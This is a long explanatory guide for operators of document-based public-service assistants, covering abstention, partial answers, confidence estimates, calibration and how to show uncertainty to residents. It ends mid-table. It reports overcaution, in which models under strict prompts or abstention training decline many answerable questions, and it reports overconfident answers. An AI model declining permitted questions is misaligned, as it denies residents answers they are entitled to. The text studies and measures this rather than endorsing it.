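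A model with instructions written for the task agreed with Mohammadi on 19 of the 20 answers, but it only had to decide whether an answer contained any unsupported claim. In a later sample, where it had to judge each part of an answer separately and spot small exaggerations, it agreed on 20 of 30 parts, and a stronger model agreed on 22. A second reading showed that Mohammadi had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases.

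### Questions the sources do not cover

An assistant's sources will sometimes lack the answer, and it should then say so. Evrópuvefur's prompt for the curated collection included this instruction, and Einarsson and colleagues found that 87% of the archive answers that failed to address the question carried a notice that the material was insufficient.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this ability in 27 models in October 2026, using the wiki for the video game Minecraft. The game's developers keep adding to it, so newer features were certain to be missing from an older copy of the wiki. The models could search only the version from 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that version and 300 were about features added to the wiki later.

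One of the 300 questions was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the old wiki covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model correctly replied that the text did not contain the answer. Another replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would provide no points. A third, working without retrieval, made up an answer of eight points. Thakur and colleagues counted only the first reply as a correct abstention, because something missing from old documents may still exist. A council's assistant would make the same mistake as the second model if it told a resident that a grant did not exist when the council had introduced it last week.

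Without retrieval, the models abstained correctly on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. That figure rose to 56.4% when they received five passages from a single search, but fell to 46.4% when they could ask for up to two more rounds of searching. The extra rounds barely changed average accuracy on the answerable questions, which went from 68.5% to 69.3%.

Extra searches probably do harm by turning up pages about similar things. One question concerned the Sulfur Cube, a new creature. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly replied that it lacked the answer. After more searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and answered as though the two were the same. Thakur and colleagues could not separate the effect of searching again from the effect of having more text to read, because giving 11 of the models ten passages at once instead of five also lowered their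 average.

Averages hide very large differences between models. With a single search, correct abstention ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how well it did. The study covered mostly open models and the cheaper commercial ones, not the strongest models of late 2026. A game wiki is also quite different from a council's rulebook, so operators need to measure abstention on their own documents.

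Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about retrieval. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. When the models could search, they correctly answered an average of 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5%, but declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

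The two studies used different kinds of unanswerable question. Xie and colleagues asked about future events, built false assumptions into questions or left out necessary details, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Searching cannot make such questions answerable. Thakur and colleagues asked for definite facts that were missing from the collection, so the retrieved pages could indicate how little relevant information was available. In both studies, further searching made models worse at abstaining. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, it kept getting worse at abstaining, while its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches. A limit of one or two searches per question looks sensible for a service like the council's.

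Xie and colleagues also found that models abstain more often when the retrieved text contains evidence that there is no answer. The council might therefore add pages on what it does not decide, such as the amount of a state pension, with the name of the office that does. This is a guess based on their result, and they did not test it on a service of this kind.

### The cost of a stricter rule

An operator can make the assistant decline more often by giving it a stricter instruction, but it may then decline questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues tested a prompt, taken from another benchmark, that told models to answer only from the supplied text. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that let them use knowledge from training, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

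The comparison makes the strict prompt look worse than it is. Each model received a single passage, and for the answerable questions it was the right passage only 46% of the time. A model that declined because it lacked the right passage was following its instructions. Much of the drop in answers under a strict rule therefore comes from poor retrieval, and the council should improve its search before it relaxes the rule.

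Models with extra training in when to abstain have a similar problem. In Thakur and colleagues' test, Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. An operator who looks only at the abstention figure would miss this, so a test needs to include both kinds of question.

### Sources that contain the wrong answer

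Abstention works badly when the collection contains a plausible but wrong answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026), Setiawan gave three small models questions from two public collections, each with five passages. In one version, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, for example by changing a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The other four passages gave no answer.

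The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they gave one at most 1% of the time. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking them to reason step by step before answering lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction made the models check whether the passages contained enough information, and in a sense the misleading ones did.

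Setiawan also tried two checks based on the model's memory. In one, the model answered each question again without any passages, and the system abstained if a confident second answer differed from the first. This cut answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but also cut answers to questions with reliable passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. In the other check, a separate program looked for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer. With this check, the system answered about as few misleading questions, 14.0%, but more of the questions with reliable passages, 54.7%.

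Both checks would serve the council poorly. The model's memory is least reliable on local rules, and a check of this kind would tend to suppress the council's own deadline whenever it differed from the most common deadline elsewhere. Checking each claim against the retrieved text wouldn't help either, because the wrong answer matches the text.

The council's misleading passages will mostly come from old pages that nobody removed, so keeping the collection up to date is the better defence. Setiawan tested only models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and larger ones may detect more errors. But even a very good model can't detect that a plausible council page expired last month if nothing on the page shows it.

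### Questions the sources cover only in part

People often ask several things at once, and the documents may cover only some of them. Mohammadi studied this problem in a pilot published in November 2026, writing five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software. In one, a student asked whether an overseas degree qualified for a course, what English test score the course required and whether an average of 70% was enough. The reference text covered one, two or all three parts, which made 30 cases, and each model answered every case five times.

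Mohammadi designed many of the incomplete texts to invite a false conclusion. One text, for a question about healthcare for migrants, stated that the applicant had to pay a health surcharge and that family members had the same entitlement as the applicant. It didn't explain what the surcharge paid for. A model could easily conclude that healthcare would be free for the whole family, which the text didn't support.

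When told to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 99% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 87%, according to the first judge, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama also became slightly too cautious and withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the text covered.

The main remaining failure was an unsupported addition to a supported answer, usually because the model made the source text sound more definite than it was. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score was 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no". The first judge found such additions in 2% of the covered parts for Claude and 8% for Llama. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17% and 19% when given the same answers. The true rate is uncertain, but Mohammadi thinks the lower figures are probably underestimates, because the first judge was worst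 at detecting this kind of exaggeration.

These small additions can do real harm. If the council writes that residents "normally" have one month to appeal and the assistant tells them they "must" appeal within one month, someone who is a week late may give up on an appeal that the council would have accepted. The citation would lead to the right page, but most readers would not notice the missing word. The council could tell the model to keep words such as "normally", "most" and "may", and to copy the exact sentence whenever it gives a deadline or an amount. Mohammadi did not test such an instruction.

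The pilot is small. One person wrote the questions, texts and marking rules and did all the marking by hand. Both judges came from Anthropic. The pilot is better evidence of the kinds of error to look for than of how often they occur in a working service.

### What to do when the documents fall short

Suppose the resident asks the assistant how long she has to appeal and whether the council would accept a late appeal because she has been ill in hospital. The council's documents give the one-month limit but don't mention late appeals. The operator can configure the assistant to respond in one of four ways.

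| Response | What the resident reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The assistant cannot answer this from the council's documents | She never learns the deadline, although the documents contain it |
| Answer in part | She has one month, and the documents don't cover late appeals | She assumes that the council never accepts them |
| Hand over to a person | A benefits officer will reply to her question | The reply comes after the deadline |
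| Search more widely and label the result | She has one month according to the council, and a page from another organisation, which the assistant names, describes when late appeals are possible | The page concerns a different benefit or another area |

Declining to answer is the easiest response to set up and test, but it serves the resident worst. It makes more sense when the parts of a question depend on each other. If a grant has two conditions and the documents cover only one, telling the resident she meets that condition might lead her to think she qualifies for the grant.

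A partial answer gives her everything the council's documents support. The system prompt should tell the model to deal with each part of a question separately, to name the part it cannot answer, and not to assume that a gap in the documents means the council would refuse. For example, the assistant could add that the documents don't cover late appeals but the council may still accept them. Mohammadi's results suggest that even small models can mostly manage this when they have the right text.

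Only handing her over to staff can lead to a decision on her own case, because whether an illness excuses a late appeal is a matter of judgment that no document could settle in advance. But a handover takes staff time, and it fails if nobody replies for three weeks. The assistant should give her the deadline before it hands her over, and pass on the whole conversation so that she doesn't have to explain her case again. None of the studies described here tested a handover, so the council would have to track how long replies take and how many residents give up waiting.

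A wider search lets the assistant answer more questions but brings back the weaker sources that Evrópuvefur's reviewers flagged. It also makes the model more likely to find a page that only resembles the right one, as happened with the Sulfur Cube. A label helps only if the resident can see which sentences it applies to, so the assistant should put outside material in a separate paragraph under the name of the organisation that published it. Microsoft's mark for official sources instead labels the answers that come from trusted documents.

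The operator also has to decide what triggers each response. Letting the model decide is simple but unreliable, since the models in Thakur and colleagues' test recognised a gap in the sources only about half the time. Fixed rules by subject are more predictable. The council could send every question about a missed deadline to a benefits officer, whatever the documents contain, and never allow a wider search for benefits questions. If the assistant's confidence estimates are reliable, the council could also have it abstain when confidence is below a set level.

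Combining two of the responses works best for the resident in this example. The assistant gives her the one-month limit with a link to the appeals page, tells her that the documents don't cover late appeals, and passes that part of her question to the benefits office the same day. If she had asked which local charities collect old furniture, a wider search with a label would have been enough, since a wrong answer would have led to a wasted phone call at most.

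## Obtain a confidence estimate and check it against results

The council could have its assistant decline to answer whenever the answer is too likely to be wrong. To do that, it needs a reliable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. One line in the system prompt can be enough to get these estimates, but checking how reliable they are takes a few hundred marked answers.

### Four ways to get an estimate

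The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. The system prompt instructs it to end each answer with the probability that the answer is right, so the resident's question about her appeal might produce "one month, 95%". This figure is the model's stated confidence. The method works with any model and adds only a few words to the reply, but the figure is often too high and can be coarse. In one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five.

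Six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). Presenting the model's answer as though the user had written it reduced the overconfidence. An operator could do this with a second request, which costs a little more and adds a short delay.

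Another way is to use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial suppliers don't release the probabilities. The main weakness is that they measure how likely the wording is, so "one month" and "a calendar month" split the probability between them although both are right. The average is also inflated if the model reasons in writing first. Once it has written "so the limit is one month", the same words are nearly certain to appear in the final answer, however poor the reasoning was.

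The operator can instead sample several answers and measure how often they match. If eight of ten answers to the resident's question are "one month", the estimate is 80%. Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one, and the software has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. A model can also make the same mistake every time. If all ten runs retrieve the same outdated page, they may all give the same wrong deadline.

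The fourth way is to have a separate checker, like the one that compares claims with the retrieved text, return a probability. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol as a checker with five "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. On 2,675 answers based on supplied documents, GPT-6 Sol and the best decision model, Perplexity Decider, both scored about 83%, the average of their accuracy on faulty answers and on sound ones. GPT-6 Sol cost about $4.10 per thousand answers and took two seconds per answer, compared with about 3 cents and a third of a second for Perplexity Decider.

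Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol scored equally but made opposite mistakes. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. For appeal deadlines, the council would probably prefer false alarms to missed errors. The cheap checkers did worse at other jobs, such as detecting that an answer had broken an instruction, where the best of them scored 71% and GPT-6 Sol scored 79%.

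A single confidence estimate can be too coarse for a long answer, whichever method produces it, because the assistant may give the right deadline but the wrong form. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims and estimates confidence in each one separately, using repeated samples and the model's own checks. The method brought confidence closer to actual accuracy on ordinary factual questions but remained unreliable on questions built on a false assumption.

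### When the sources may be wrong

In a service that uses retrieval, a checker's "95%" is only the estimated chance that the answer matches the retrieved page, which may be out of date. Suppose 95% of answers match their page and the council's audits find 10% of its benefits pages out of date. The chance that an answer is right is then about 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%, if the two kinds of error are unrelated and never cancel out.

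Asking the model for its confidence doesn't solve this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave small open models a passage with the right answer, then added two passages that supported a wrong one. The models stated about the same confidence as before, but it predicted much less reliably whether they were right. Adding two irrelevant passages made them more confident.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found less harm from extra passages. When at least one document supported the right answer, stated confidence matched the results very well, and adding unhelpful documents made little difference. The match was worse when no document supported the right answer. Both studies found confidence less reliable when the retrieved text was contradictory or lacked the answer, which is when the council would most want to rely on it.

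### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant's confidence estimates are calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, and estimates can have either property without the other.

Suppose the council marks 100 of its assistant's answers and sorts them by stated confidence.

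| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so stated confidence is off by 11 points on average. When a model states many different confidence levels, researchers usually group its answers into ten confidence bands of equal width and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. ECE depends partly on where the bands begin and end, and it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

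The council can fix calibration by relabelling the two groups 80% and 65%, which brings the calibration error on these 100 answers to zero but leaves discrimination unchanged. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and assigning confidence at random scores 0.5 on average.

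The council's 74 right and 26 wrong answers make 1,924 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher label in 48 × 14 = 672 pairs, and the labels tie in 940. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924 = 0.59, only a little better than chance. Relabelling doesn't change it because the groups stay in the same order. Labelling every answer 74% would be perfectly calibrated on these data, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

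### When to answer and when to decline

How confident an assistant should be before answering depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and declining scores 0. If the answer is right with probability p, answering scores p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than zero when p(1 + c) is greater than c, so the assistant should answer when p exceeds c/(1 + c).

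If the council decides that one wrong appeal deadline does as much harm as nine right ones do good, c is 9 and the threshold is 90%. With the uncorrected labels, the assistant releases the 60 answers it gave at 95%. The 48 right answers add 48 points and the 12 wrong ones subtract 108, for a total of −60. With the corrected labels, both groups fall below 90%, so the assistant declines all 100 questions and the total is 0.

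An assistant that declines everything is of little use, though, and only separating right answers from wrong ones more accurately would change that. If another signal could split the 60 answers into a group of 40 with 39 right and a group of 20 with 9 right, the council could release the 40 for a net gain of 39 − 9 = 30.

For parking questions, the council might set c at 3, which gives a threshold of 75%. The assistant then releases the same 60 answers with the original or the corrected labels, for a net gain of 48 − 36 = 12. Correcting the labels changes which answers the assistant releases only if it moves a group across the threshold.

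Declining is rarely worth exactly 0, and if it is worth d, the threshold becomes (c + d)/(1 + c). With c at 9, the threshold rises to 95% if d is 0.5, as it might be when a benefits officer replies the same day. If declining leaves the resident with nobody to ask, d might be −2, which lowers the threshold to 70%. The council should set these values separately for each subject.

### How the methods compare

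*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) tested several methods on trivia questions with the same small model, Llama 3 8B. One was a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Operators of commercial assistants can't use a probe because they don't have access to that activity.

| Method | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
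|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Ask it to reason first | 0.307 | 0.638 |
| Token probabilities | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |

Token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated as stated confidence but separated right answers from wrong ones much better. This separation matters more to an operator than calibration does, because relabelling the scores can easily fix poor calibration but can't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

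Rankings like this one depend heavily on the measurement method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested each of five open models on each of four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. One version used the bare question, and another used the full prompt that had produced the answer.

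Changing the text shifted the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probabilities by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average difference of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which method was better calibrated. Discrimination was just as sensitive to the text. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence.

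Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, so an operator that uses token probabilities should measure them with the exact prompt the service uses and shouldn't choose a method from a published comparison alone. Kim and Kang tested short answers from open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the leading commercial models is unknown.

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers and had them rate their confidence in each. Confidence was only 5.6 percentage points higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it was higher for the wrong one. If the council's staff paste in an answer from elsewhere and ask the assistant how sure it is, the figure will be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

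### How well current models do

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people.

This pattern was especially clear in a test that asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and to state how likely the guess was to be close. The true probability came from life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to fall within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Models that reason before answering adjusted to the difficulty much better. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with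 the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

This pattern makes it risky to apply the same correction to every subject. If the council lowers every confidence figure by nine points, the figures for bin collection days, which are already too low, will fall further, and those for complicated benefit rules will still be too high.

A newer model can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, whereas some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. But when the same model answered finance and insurance questions from a folder of documents in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), it stated about 98% confidence and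 was right 83% of the time.

The Ultra version of the model was even further off in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked it to pick open conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving. For the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its average predicted chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved 9 (10.3%). Its predictions still had some value as a ranking (AUROC 0.71). It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. The model made these forecasts before attempting very hard problems, so the council should not expect the confidence an assistant states in finished answers about parking permits to be that far off.

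Sánchez's test is closer to the council's service because the answers came from documents. When only the relevant documents were in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Recalibration can't fix this, because the council could relabel the answers 83% but would still have no way to choose which ones to withhold.

Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. In the same condition, its answers in the top band averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, they averaged 93.5% confidence and were right 88.9% of the time. Fable 5 did worse just below that band, where 46 answers across the two conditions averaged about 86% confidence but only 30 (65%) were right. Sánchez used 41 questions, each up to three times per condition. The marking program rejected some correct answers because of their wording,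 so the true overconfidence may be smaller.

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks models on 2,500 very hard questions and lists a calibration error for most models. The most accurate model scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39 points, and the next scored 46.5% with an error of 20. Errors were above 80 when the test first appeared, so calibration has improved.

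*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Someone who guessed on every four-choice question and stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest. An operator that switches to a cheaper version of a model may therefore lose a usable confidence figure, even if the answers remain acceptable.

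### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to give better confidence estimates. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues had a model answer a question and then state its confidence from 0 to 10. A program marked the answer and gave the model a reward of log(q) if it was right and log(1 − q) if it was wrong, where q is the confidence as a fraction.

This formula gives the model the highest average reward when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose its answers to a certain kind of question are right 80% of the time. If it states 80% confidence, its average reward is 0.8 × log(0.8) + 0.2 × log(0.2) = −0.50. If it states 90%, the average falls to −0.54, because the heavier penalty for wrong answers outweighs the gain on right ones. If it states 60%, the average is −0.59. To maximize its reward, the model therefore has to learn how often it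 is right.

On the trivia questions, training cut ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, better than any other method the researchers compared. Accuracy stayed at 63% because they rewarded only the confidence figure and left the answers unchanged. Unlike relabelling, the training improved discrimination as well as calibration.

The benefits carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665, but the model's confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. On a set of common-sense questions, AUROC improved but ECE did not. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and each training run took seven days on one graphics processor.

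A council that rents a commercial model usually can't train it this way and has to rely on what the developer has done. An operator that runs its own open model could, but would still need to check the result on its own questions. Correction after training can still help. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), combining a similar kind of training with a standard correction afterwards tended to give the best calibration.

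### Recalibrating on the operator's own questions

An operator can correct the confidence estimates without changing the model by measuring how often past answers at each confidence level were right. The steps below combine findings from several studies, and nobody has tested them together in a public service.

1. Settle the set-up first. Record the model version, the system prompt, the wording of the request for confidence, the scale and the search settings. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not carry over to another.

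2. Draw a random sample of a few hundred logged answers, with personal details removed, and include confident ones. Checking only the doubtful answers would miss the errors at 95%, which do the most damage. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated such audits of GPT-5.5. With 200 marked answers, sampling each confidence group in proportion to its size gave an estimate of overall accuracy that was typically off by 2.5 points. Taking equal numbers from each group gave an error of 4.6 points. If a small group matters for the threshold, mark extra answers from it, but weight each group by its true size when working out the overall figures.

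3. Have staff mark each answer against the rule in force, whatever the retrieved page says. An answer that faithfully repeats an expired page then counts as wrong, and the corrected figure will reflect errors in the sources as well as in the model. Using another model to do the marking saves less than it seems to, because staff must first measure how often that model is wrong. In Choi and colleagues' main test, this reduced the number of human marks needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of models, even under favourable assumptions.

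4. Set aside half of the marked answers for testing. For the other half, compare stated confidence with the share right, separately for each subject that has enough answers. Work out AUROC too. If it is close to 0.5, try another method of estimating confidence, since no relabelling will help.

5. Fit the correction. The simplest kind replaces each group's label with the share that was right, as in the worked example. Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, which makes it less likely to mistake chance for a pattern when the sample is small. In one test in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling cut a small model's ECE from 0.176 to 0.026, while relabelling by group raised it to 0.232. The amount of data needed varies. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 marked examples already helped substantially, but some sets of questions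 needed more for a stable improvement.

6. Apply the correction to the answers set aside and measure ECE again. The error on the answers used for fitting will look too good, just as it fell to exactly zero in the worked example.

7. Set the threshold with a margin for chance. If 48 of 60 answers are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. To be reasonably sure that a group is right more than 90% of the time, the council would need to find at least 96 right answers out of 100.

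### Noticing when the correction is out of date

A correction describes one model in one set-up, so a new version can make it too strict or too lenient. Suppose the council has learned to read "95%" as 80%, and the supplier releases a better model whose answers at 95% are right 93% of the time. The old correction would keep these answers below the 90% threshold for benefit deadlines, so residents would not get answers that were good enough to release. If the new model is more overconfident, the correction will let through answers that the assistant should have withheld.

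The easiest warning sign to monitor is a change in the share of answers at each level of stated confidence, which the council can track from week to week without marking any answers. If the share stated at 95% confidence jumps suddenly from 60% to 85%, something has changed, such as the model, the prompt or the mix of questions. A steady share doesn't prove that accuracy has held up, because a new model can give the same confidence figures and be right less often.

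A fixed test set makes the cause easier to find. The council keeps about 200 questions with agreed answers and a frozen copy of the documents. It runs the test before and after every announced update, and once a month in case of unannounced ones. Because the questions and documents stay the same, a lasting change in the results probably comes from the model or the settings. The test can't reveal problems with new rules or new kinds of question, so staff should also mark a small random sample of live answers each month.

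Some variation is due to chance. If the corrected label is 80% and the council marks 100 such answers, it should expect 72 to 88 correct answers about 95% of the time. A count outside that range is a good reason to fit the correction again. A smaller sample would reveal only large changes, so it makes sense to combine the monthly results for as long as the set-up stays the same.

After a major update, the council should stop using the old correction until the test set has confirmed it. Until then, it can use its fixed rules by subject, which don't depend on the model's confidence.

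## Show confidence to users

The council can use confidence estimates to decide which answers to release without showing the estimates to residents. If it does show them, a resident who sees that an answer is doubtful can phone the benefits office before acting on it. But a misleading estimate could make her doubt a correct answer or trust a wrong one.

### The display options

Displays of confidence use numbers, graphics or wording, according to *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on helping people handle uncertainty in long answers. An operator has five main options and can combine some of them.

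| Display | What the resident sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "One month (92% confident)" | People interpret the same number differently |
| Verbal level | "One month. Confidence: high" | It hides differences within a level |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think you have one month" | It can make people less willing to use the assistant at all |
| Highlighting | The words "one month" shaded in red | Shading can clutter the answer, and may reflect doubt about wording only |
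| Signal only when confidence is low | Usually nothing, but a warning on doubtful answers | She may take the lack of a warning as a guarantee |

Words are less precise than percentages, but users may interpret them more consistently. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) notes that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. Its experiment therefore used the labels "high", "medium" and "low", but did not test whether these worked better than numbers.

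### "I'm not sure, but"

Much of the advice on wording goes back to one experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Everyone could search the internet.

One of the three AI groups saw no hedges. The other two saw a hedge on half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

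| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The evidence for preferring "I'm not sure" to "it's not clear" is weaker than it looks. People often recommend the first-person wording because only first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The impersonal hedge also had the larger effect when hedged and unhedged answers were compared within each group. People in the impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, and the difference was not significant.

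The first-person wording may have made people warier of the assistant as a whole. The group given this wording was significantly less willing to use the assistant in future than either of the other AI groups. About 21% of them attributed the hedges to the assistant's limitations, compared with 7% of the group given impersonal wording, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

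Later work has not settled which wording is better. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested only the first-person form. Their participants opened the cited source for 70% of trivia answers with "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers without it. When they opened the source, they were much more likely to accept the answer if the source supported it. But the pilot had only six participants, and the researchers did not report how many of the accepted answers were right. In the much larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges made no significant difference to how often people opened links. However, people in the first-person group reported searching the internet more often for hedged answers (34.1%) than for unhedged ones (23.0%).

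Hedges placed at random improved accuracy, probably because they made people rely less on the assistant. It was wrong half the time and people did better without it, so almost anything that reduced their reliance would have helped. This would not apply to a council assistant that is usually right.

To help users of an assistant that is usually right, hedges have to fall mainly on its wrong answers. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3 points. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised that share from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 80% of the time, a rough calculation shows that a randomly placed first-person hedge would lower their accuracy by about 0.7 points (0.8 × (−3.0) + 0.2 × 8.4). The impersonal hedge would lower it by 6.3 points.

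### Lower reliance or better discrimination

When people agree with an assistant less often, they may be rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones, so researchers have to examine responses to right and wrong answers separately.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people and recordings of a puzzle game. In each recording, a person described a puzzle piece, and an AI picked one and reported what it had done. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the report whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

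The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the wrong moves only. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of right moves. They detected errors about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers knew in advance which moves were wrong, and an operator doesn't. When they based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones (AUROC about 0.55), participants responded to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

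In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used uncalibrated confidence scores from a real model, GPT-4o mini. They gave 192 people eight medical questions, and the AI again answered half correctly. One group saw no confidence information. The second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments with a score for each, and the fourth saw red shading on lower-confidence words.

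The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong answers without and with each display. The figures for Kim and colleagues compare how often the same group accepted unhedged and hedged answers.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge at random (Kim and colleagues) | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
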